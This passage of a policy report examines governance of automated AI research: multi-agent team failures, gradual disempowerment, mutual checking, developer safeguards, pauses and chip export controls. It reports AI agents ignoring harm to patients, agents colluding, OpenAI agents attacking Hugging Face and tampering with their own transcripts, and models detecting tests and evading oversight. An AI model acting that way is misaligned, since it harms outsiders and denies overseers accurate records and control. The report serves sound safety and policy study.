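In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine agents ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the task about 30 times for each model and type of team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with the two weakest models.

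More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or even tests of a team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but treated it as someone else's problem. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for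 only one model.

Psychologists call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, after studies of bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. It can occur even when every agent is well trained. Developers have good reasons to train agents to stay within their assigned work, since an agent that rewrites others' code uninvited can also do damage.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole program. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams that did both were usually about as safe as a single agent. A similar arrangement worked for teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for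 ethically doubtful clients.

All nine agents had one owner, who could appoint a safety lead. Companies that supply parts of a larger system to each other have no equivalent, unless a contract or a regulator gives someone the job.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people. They compared one coordinating agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users needed the same scarce resource. In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use. In another, programmers competed to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The agents could send each other messages, but the groups with separate agents still did worse:

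| Setting and measure | Model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget: share of the best possible result | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Shared program: share of the best possible result | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

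In a fourth setting, groups of users placed a shared food order or booked a trip together. One user in each group had a special request, which the coordinator met about twice as often as the teams did.

The reasons differed. With the AI budget, many agents did nothing, and a larger share stayed idle in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had the information they needed but failed to use it. For 80% of the missed patients whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually knew all the urgent facts. With the shared orders, almost every request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having read it.

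Each remedy addressed a specific failure. A rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% for running them again. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%. So separate owners don't necessarily do worse than a central planner. But in each case the researchers could study the failures and change the rules for everyone, which is much harder when the agents belong to rival companies.

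Both studies used artificial tasks with built-in conflicts. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but Paliskara and colleagues also tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba and found similar problems. An AI company could repeat the comparison on its own research by giving the same project to one agent and to its usual team, then checking whether anyone had tested the complete result.

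### Competition that removes human influence

In the studies of teams, some agent could have done better for the group, but competition between owners could harm people even if no agent made a mistake. Christiano described part of this problem in "What failure looks like" (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as a company's profit or a low number of reported crimes. They would improve more slowly at pursuing what they really care about, such as a good life or actual safety. Institutions would then increasingly follow the measures, and people would gradually lose the ability to correct them. The same essay also describes a separate scenario with a more familiar kind of misalignment, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

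In 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch described a *multipolar* failure, one with many powerful actors and no single winner. In his story, companies automate their management because their competitors do. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and grow faster than other companies. People find it harder and harder to tell whether this production benefits them, and it eventually uses up resources they need to survive. Critch stressed that the process doesn't depend on any particular company. If one withdraws, a competitor takes over its role, so making one company's AI safer doesn't stop the process.

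*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions need them. A company that treats its workers badly may lose them, and a government that ruins its citizens loses their taxes. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments can prosper without people's cooperation, so they have less reason to serve people. The changes can reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and weaker democratic control can make it easier to replace more workers. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose power this way even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power or scheming against humans.

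Competition could reduce human control over decisions without anyone choosing that outcome. In a simple example, two companies start with equal sales. One requires human approval for every important decision and grows by 20% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 30%. After 20 years, the second company has 83% of their combined sales. Neither company has changed its policy, and all of their AI systems have obeyed their owners, but people now approve a much smaller share of decisions.

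The example assumes that human approval remains a disadvantage and that nobody objects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the second assumption. He writes that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people who feel threatened to organise, demand new laws and refuse to use some technologies. Responses would also differ between countries. Local opposition to American data centres is an early sign of such resistance.

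Jedlička's objection is good evidence against an uninterrupted decline, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. Strikes work because employers need workers, and they become less effective as AI takes over jobs. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, before people know how serious the problem will become. AI companies could also respond to one country's restrictions by moving to another. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict even before such AI arrives.

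Another objection is that owners could use obedient AI to avoid this outcome. If all the companies would be better off keeping people in charge, their AI systems could help them negotiate an agreement and check that everyone follows it. This is plausible if there are few owners and all of them stand to lose, but less so if some owners gain from the race while the harm falls on people who own no AI and are not part of the negotiation.

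No experiment can reproduce a change that takes decades and involves a whole economy, but people can check some of the argument's predictions. Organisations that remove human approval should expand at the expense of those that keep it, and citizens and customers should find it harder to reverse decisions that most of them oppose. The necessary first step, replacing most human work, has not happened so far, and most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on jobs.

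### When independent systems can check one another

Having many owners could also make AI safer. A company can use one developer's model to look for flaws in another's, and rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures. If one system misbehaves, the others can resist it. Tomašev and colleagues add that the messages and payments between agents are easier to inspect than the internal workings of one huge model, so a network might be easier to govern if someone sets rules for the agents' market.

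The benefit of using several reviewers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 20% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of these flaws will get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, which hides 10% of the flaws from all of them, slightly more than 10% will get past all three, even if their other mistakes are independent. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not reduce this below 10%.

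**Shared base models.** Reviewers built from one base model probably share more blind spots than reviewers from different developers. Reviewers sold under different brand names may not be independent, because several companies may have customised the same open-weight model or trained on answers from the same teacher model. The failed reviews in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem, because the safety leads often succeeded while running on the same model as the reviewers and programmers. Unlike the reviewers, the leads were responsible for the whole system and had the authority to change it. A reviewer from another developer might also fail without that responsibility and authority.

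Agents that are supposed to check each other may collude instead, even without a secret agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, by reacting to the market. Agents can also treat each other's behaviour as permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that one agent justified continuing by pointing to what its peers were doing.

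**Common incentives.** Systems with different designs and honest owners can still fail in the same way if they face the same pressure. Tomašev and colleagues note that thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. If customers can't tell which agents are safe, they will tend to buy the cheaper ones, and every developer will have a reason to check less. Competition exposes flaws that customers notice, such as crashes, but it gives companies much less reason to look for harm that falls on outsiders or appears only years later.

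Mutual checking also requires the checkers to be capable enough. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. If advances spread quickly, rivals may keep up and preserve those checks. If one company gets far ahead, its rivals' models may be too weak to find flaws in its newest systems, and the rivals can't inspect a model it uses only internally.

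## Safeguards that act on the developer

Staff can inspect a model that their company uses only internally, and so can outsiders if a law or an agreement gives them access. Most proposals for governing automated AI research therefore concentrate on the developer. They rely on six main tools:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | Who acts | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | AI that can replace research staff, or much faster progress | The developer | Training or use of the model until protections improve, if the rule is binding |
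| Oversight of internal deployment | A plan to use a new model in the company's own research | Company leaders or outside evaluators | That use, until they approve it |
| Incident report | An AI system that escapes its limits or sabotages work | The developer, then a regulator or other developers | Nothing directly, though it can prompt a fix or a pause |
| Outside audit | A schedule, or an auditor's choice of project | Independent auditors | The audited work, if failing the audit blocks it |
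| Speed limit | The end of a training run | The developer | Use of the new model in research for a fixed time |
| Pause | A company decision, a law or an international agreement | One developer or several | All the training or research it covers |

### Thresholds for automated research

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, AI research passes the threshold in either of two cases:

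- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate in the second case is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold, and at twice the rate it would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

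In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a company does not pass the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, the company depends heavily on AI for its research but has not passed the threshold. This suits a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, but is less suitable for detecting a loss of human oversight, which could happen at any pace.

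Passing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything, but Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important evidence. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, that each developer make a strong argument that its models would not help even a well-resourced state or a malicious insider cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to meet this standard alone.

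An earlier version of the policy also had a lower threshold. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would have reached it when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Any precise threshold can fail to track the danger it is meant to indicate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Measurement is also a problem. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the company had passed the threshold.

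### Oversight of internal deployment

A safety rule that applies only when a company releases a model comes too late if the model has already spent months improving its successor. Anthropic's policy covers part of this period. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. The report must include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses such risks. If a round of improvement takes three months, the model could do a third of a round's research in those 30 days.

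Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. All of these decision-makers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

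Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring an independent evaluator, such as an accredited private auditor or a government body, to test AI systems before internal deployment. They also suggest running certain tests and research systems in isolation, for example on a network with no outside connection, to make it harder for an AI system to escape or for anyone to steal its parameters.

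Even an approved model needs supervision, and AI can do only part of it. Anthropic found that having Claude automatically review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Such reviews are a useful extra check on human reviewers.

### What companies would report

Outsiders can't judge how close a company is to an intelligence explosion without data that only the company has. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring developers to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. The indicators answer three questions:

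- *Could an explosion happen?* Companies would report how much computing, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks hold back their progress. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers.
- *Has it started?* The indicators here include the share of research contributions that AI produces and the growth of algorithmic efficiency.
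- *Are people still in control?* Companies would describe how they decide to expand internal deployment, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, how they oversee it, and what incidents have occurred.

The breakdown of spending would fill one of the largest gaps in the economic evidence, because economists need it to estimate r, the returns to research effort.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published six months earlier, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics:

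| Metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| 1. Tests of research ability | How well AI does tasks such as reproducing papers or choosing ideas |
| 2. Comparison trials | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform on the same tasks |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | The share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch |
| 4. Misalignment tests | AI systems' tendency and ability to deceive, cheat or sabotage |
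| 5. Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed for a given level of performance |
| 6. Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research priorities, training runs and deployments |
| 8. Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours, including time spent on oversight |
| 9. Reviews of past defects | The share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of oversight |
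| 10. Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour |
| 11. Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their performance varies |
| 12. Use of computing | The split of computing among research activities |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of all research spending |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do with each level of human approval, or with none |

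No single metric is reliable. The capital share could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. Misalignment tests may give results that are too favourable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and defects in its work become more common, the company probably needs more oversight.

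They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. For example, if AI makes capabilities teams three times as fast and safety teams only one and a half times as fast, safety work falls behind even though both groups report a gain.

Companies could start fairly easily with permission lists and surveys about important decisions, while reviews of past defects would take the most work. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so companies could report them confidentially to a government, which might publish only industry totals. When improvement is spread across many firms, totals would be more useful than separate company reports because they could show the whole field speeding up, although they would include only the firms that report.

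### What laws and company frameworks require

Governments have begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, for example through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU code calls for "Safety and Security Reports". Williams and Freund think both are broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

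Chan and colleagues still find gaps in these rules. Some don't adequately cover internal use of AI for research, and others don't name the indicators that a company must report. A developer might therefore comply fully without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly define how much understanding is enough.

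Voluntary frameworks are common. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting one. Anthropic describes OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as broadly similar to its own original policy. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on automation, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

### Incident reports

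A developer can report an incident only if it notices the incident. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the first things an investigator would read. Better detection can also make a company look worse, because the company finds incidents it would previously have missed.

Red-teaming can help correct for incidents that oversight misses. Suppose a company's oversight systems catch 40% of testers' sabotage attempts, and the company records 12 real incidents in a year. If real sabotage is equally easy to catch, there were probably about 30. An AI system that chooses its moment carefully might be harder to catch than the testers, so the true number could be higher.

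Chan and colleagues want developers and data-centre operators to agree on emergency procedures in advance, including ways to pause specific research workloads. They also suggest that countries share incident reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons AI companies must slow down. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomes American steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

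When several companies build on each other's models, the developer that finds a flaw also has to tell the companies that inherited it. For example, a company that had bought OpenAI's goblin-filled outputs as training data would have needed a report from OpenAI to learn the cause.

### Outside audits

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have, and it has since begun working with them. The evaluators are meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as another example.

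Access alone doesn't let an auditor stop anything. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which failure has a definite consequence. An independent auditor selects a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

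If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release its work.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a company's staff don't understand 10% of its research contributions, an auditor who picks 20 contributions at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that staff don't understand. If the share is 1%, the chance falls to 18%, so sampling is much better at detecting a general decline in understanding than a single hidden flaw.

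Such audits are plausibly needed. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. But comments are a crude measure of attention, and nobody has shown that comprehension audits would prevent serious failures.

These audits would also cover some material from other firms, because adding a new dataset counts as a research contribution. Staff who bought data without learning how the supplier made it might fail the audit. But the auditor could question only the buyers unless the supplier also agreed to be audited.

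### Speed limits

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period during which it will not apply a new model that advances the frontier "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It can presumably still use the model for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

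If each round of improvement takes 91 days, a company completes about four a year. Adding 14 days to each round reduces this to about 3.5, adding 60 days reduces it to about 2.4, and adding 90 days reduces it to about 2. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model would keep doing research during the delay.

The same 14-day wait adds 15% to a three-month round and almost half to a one-month round. By Ord's theorem, it would also rule out infinite growth in finite time, since no round could be shorter than 14 days. But if a developer improves one model in many small steps, somebody has to decide which step counts as a new model.

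Häggström considers 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that recursive improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once it takes off. If the full wait delays each generation, the waits would add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes a slowdown will provide for alignment research. On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. Häggström's criticism is therefore strong against Anthropic's present commitment but weaker against the law Amodei proposes, though he would still object to that law because he wants companies to stop altogether.

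Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No specific incident prompted the delay.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In his September essay he argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the alignment of later ones. Current models can deceive and act as agents, so researchers could use the extra time from a slowdown to study them.

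His industry-wide plan includes mandatory testing and, Ortutay reports, a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

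### What one company's pause would achieve

The effect of a pause depends on how much of the feedback loop it covers. Suppose AI companies can all use each other's discoveries, so their research effort forms a single pool. In the Jones equation, the flow of new ideas is proportional to that effort raised to the power λ. If a firm that supplies a quarter of the effort pauses and λ is 0.5, the flow falls to

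0.75^0.5 = 0.87

of its previous level, and the field slows by about 13%. But if the whole loop is inside that firm, research effort falls to zero and progress stops.

| Share of research effort that pauses | Slowdown if λ is 0.5 | Slowdown if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A six-month pause by the first firm would delay the field by less than a month. Even if the firm never returned, the slowdown would fade, because the remaining firms would use up the easy ideas more slowly. If r is one and the remaining research effort keeps tripling every year, the field's total delay would be about three months.

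The calculation assumes that rivals don't respond. They could cancel out the pause by increasing their effort by a third, perhaps by hiring the firm's researchers or renting chips it no longer needs. They might instead pause too.

The value of λ is another assumption. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research and get 1.40. That is above the model's usual limit of one and would mean that researchers make each other more productive. At 1.40, the pause would slow the field by 33%.

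The calculation also treats one firm's research as a substitute for another's. In the ring of five firms that depend on each other's gains, a pause by any one could end the acceleration. A pause by the leader could have an unusually large effect if followers rely on distilling its models. A firm's share of research effort is therefore a poor guide to the effect of its pausing when the others can't replace what it supplies.

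### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company then replaced this commitment with public safety goals, Risk Reports and recommendations for the industry, but kept its existing protections.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that one company can't control the total risk. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

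Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models appeared before longer laboratory studies had finished. A company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. Williams and Freund add that the old policy created a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had passed a threshold could force the company to stop.

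Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outside observers concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were now worthless. Williams and Freund worried mainly that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering more transparency in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

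However, the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. From the second version onwards, an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

The 13% example supports Anthropic's main reason if rivals can replace most of its work. But it leaves out one of the critics' best arguments, which is that a leading company that gave up revenue by stopping would show that it considered the danger serious, and this might persuade governments or competitors to act. A Risk Report describing the same danger would be less convincing if the company carried on.

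Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have adequate protections. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

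The first promise applies when much of the fastest loop would be inside Anthropic, which is when a pause by the company would be most effective. It doesn't apply when several developers are close together, as they appear to be now. The second could apply to such a group, but a single careless competitor would cancel it. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### Rules for the few companies with the fastest loops

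Distributed improvement weakens each of these safeguards in a different way. Anthropic's threshold is met only if automated research, rather than something like more computing power, causes much of the acceleration. If AI at a chip designer doubled the power of the chips Anthropic buys, Anthropic's models might improve much faster without the company passing the threshold. The 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic's own research. Once a model is on sale, customers may use it to improve other AI systems, and an auditor inside Anthropic wouldn't see most of that work.

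These are good reasons not to rely on developer rules alone, but the rules can still be valuable while the fastest improvement loops are inside a few AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If AI research accelerates sharply, inspectors at these companies would have the best chance of noticing it early.

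A rule for several companies can also achieve much more than a promise by one. If the firms supplying three-quarters of research effort paused together, the field would slow by half with λ at 0.5, nearly four times the effect of the single firm's pause. None of them would fall behind the others, though firms outside the agreement could catch up. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination face legal difficulties and would need government support.

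Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. The favoured company might then gain the kind of lead that would let it outgrow the rest.

Governments also have to decide which companies to cover. Chan and colleagues suggest stricter rules for companies whose AI research ability is at the frontier or above a fixed level. A rule based on the frontier stays limited to a few leaders, but it leaves out followers whose models become dangerous a few months later. A fixed level would cover those followers, but if open-weight models reached it, the rule would also have to cover anyone who downloaded one and had enough chips to use it for AI research.

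## Safeguards that act on shared inputs, agent markets and society

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to improve it. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and data centres with thousands of them are hard to hide. A government can therefore restrict chips without knowing who will make the next discovery. It can also set rules for trade between agents, whoever owns them, or prepare society for harm from any source. These safeguards suit distributed improvement because they don't depend on finding one responsible developer, but each has gaps.

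### Export controls

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. If the controls leave a Chinese developer with a quarter of the computing it would otherwise have, and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it needs about 15 months of algorithmic progress to make up for the missing chips. This fits the conclusion of *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

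Export controls mostly change who has the chips. If manufacturers sell the same number to American companies instead, the world's research computing doesn't fall, and the controls can slow a Chinese developer while helping an American one pull further ahead. To slow the whole industry, governments would have to limit the total supply of chips or the computing that companies may use for AI research. A worldwide freeze on new chips would interrupt the loops that run through chip design and revenue, but not the software loop, which in the growth models is near the borderline between slowing down and speeding up.

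American policy has since loosened. The government decided to allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to be changing China's push to develop its own chips.

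The Chinese government limits the supply too. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as an H100, so these chips have about as much computing power as SpaceXAI used in total at the end of 2025.

### Smuggling and location checks

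*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each was equivalent to an H100, together they had about a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used in December 2025. The true number is very uncertain because the smuggling schemes investigators have uncovered, of which there are more than ten, give only a minimum. The total is twice what investigators found if they missed half the smuggled chips, and ten times as large if they missed 90%.

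Smuggling is hard to prevent because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, often without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the US export controls, has very few resources to trace these chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

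Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had worked with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to compare ways to check a chip's location. They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and several kinds of electronic tracking. Only physical inspections and "pings" met all their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

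A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The owner could cheat by having another device near the server answer for the chip, so the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that the owner can't copy. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version seems feasible and fairly cheap, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips.

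The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill, introduced in May 2025, would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Congress is considering including it in the annual defence bill. An industry association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a congressman who co-sponsors the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

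Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It allows "periodic" audits, which owners might anticipate, so they could move illegal chips back before an inspector arrives. It also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirements. At the average rate in the smuggling estimate, another 225,000 chips could reach China in that time. A year seems long enough to introduce useful checks, since Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, presents a range of them that governments could introduce in about that time.

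Better tracking would leave a larger problem unsolved, because a ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Crawford notes that some Chinese companies use advanced chips without taking delivery of them. Chips that a company rents in a data centre abroad will pass every location check.

### Reporting and verifying computing

A regulator that wants to limit research itself has to know what chips are being used for, and counting them is a good start. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days. Together they do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the owner reports only one training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the regulator knows that about 97% of the calculations are missing from the report and can ask what they were for.

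It is hard to check how developers use their computing power because they train models, run experiments and serve customers on the same kinds of chips. A rule covering only large training runs would miss most research, since experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Covering all research would mean distinguishing an agent writing code for a customer from one writing code for the developer's next model, although the chips do almost identical work. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated AI research, and funding for research on how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Researchers still have to develop some of the methods such an agreement would need.

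Efficiency gains make any fixed limit on training compute less effective over time. Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ calculations because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same ability two years later with about 10²⁵ calculations, without a licence. The data centre is also easier to hide because it uses less power. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, but the 11,000 that could do the same job two years later need only about 16.

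The government could lower the threshold by two-thirds each year, but the rule would then cover more and more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists. Better algorithms weaken export controls less, because these controls aim to keep one country's developers behind another's. If both sides' algorithms improve equally, a developer with a quarter of its rival's chips still has a quarter of its rival's effective computing. Limits on computing therefore preserve a lead better than they prevent everyone from reaching a given ability.

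### Limits on open weights and distillation

A developer with few chips can use less computing power by building on another company's model. A government could limit this by requiring safety tests or a waiting period before a developer publishes a model's weights, or by banning publication above some level of ability. It would have to act before publication because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If open models otherwise trail closed ones by three months, a six-month wait would give society nine months to prepare for general access to a new ability.

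Such a rule would bind only developers under that government's authority. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the leaders than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American ban would stop American developers from publishing their models' weights, but anyone could still download the better Chinese model. To limit the worldwide supply of open models, the United States would need China's cooperation.

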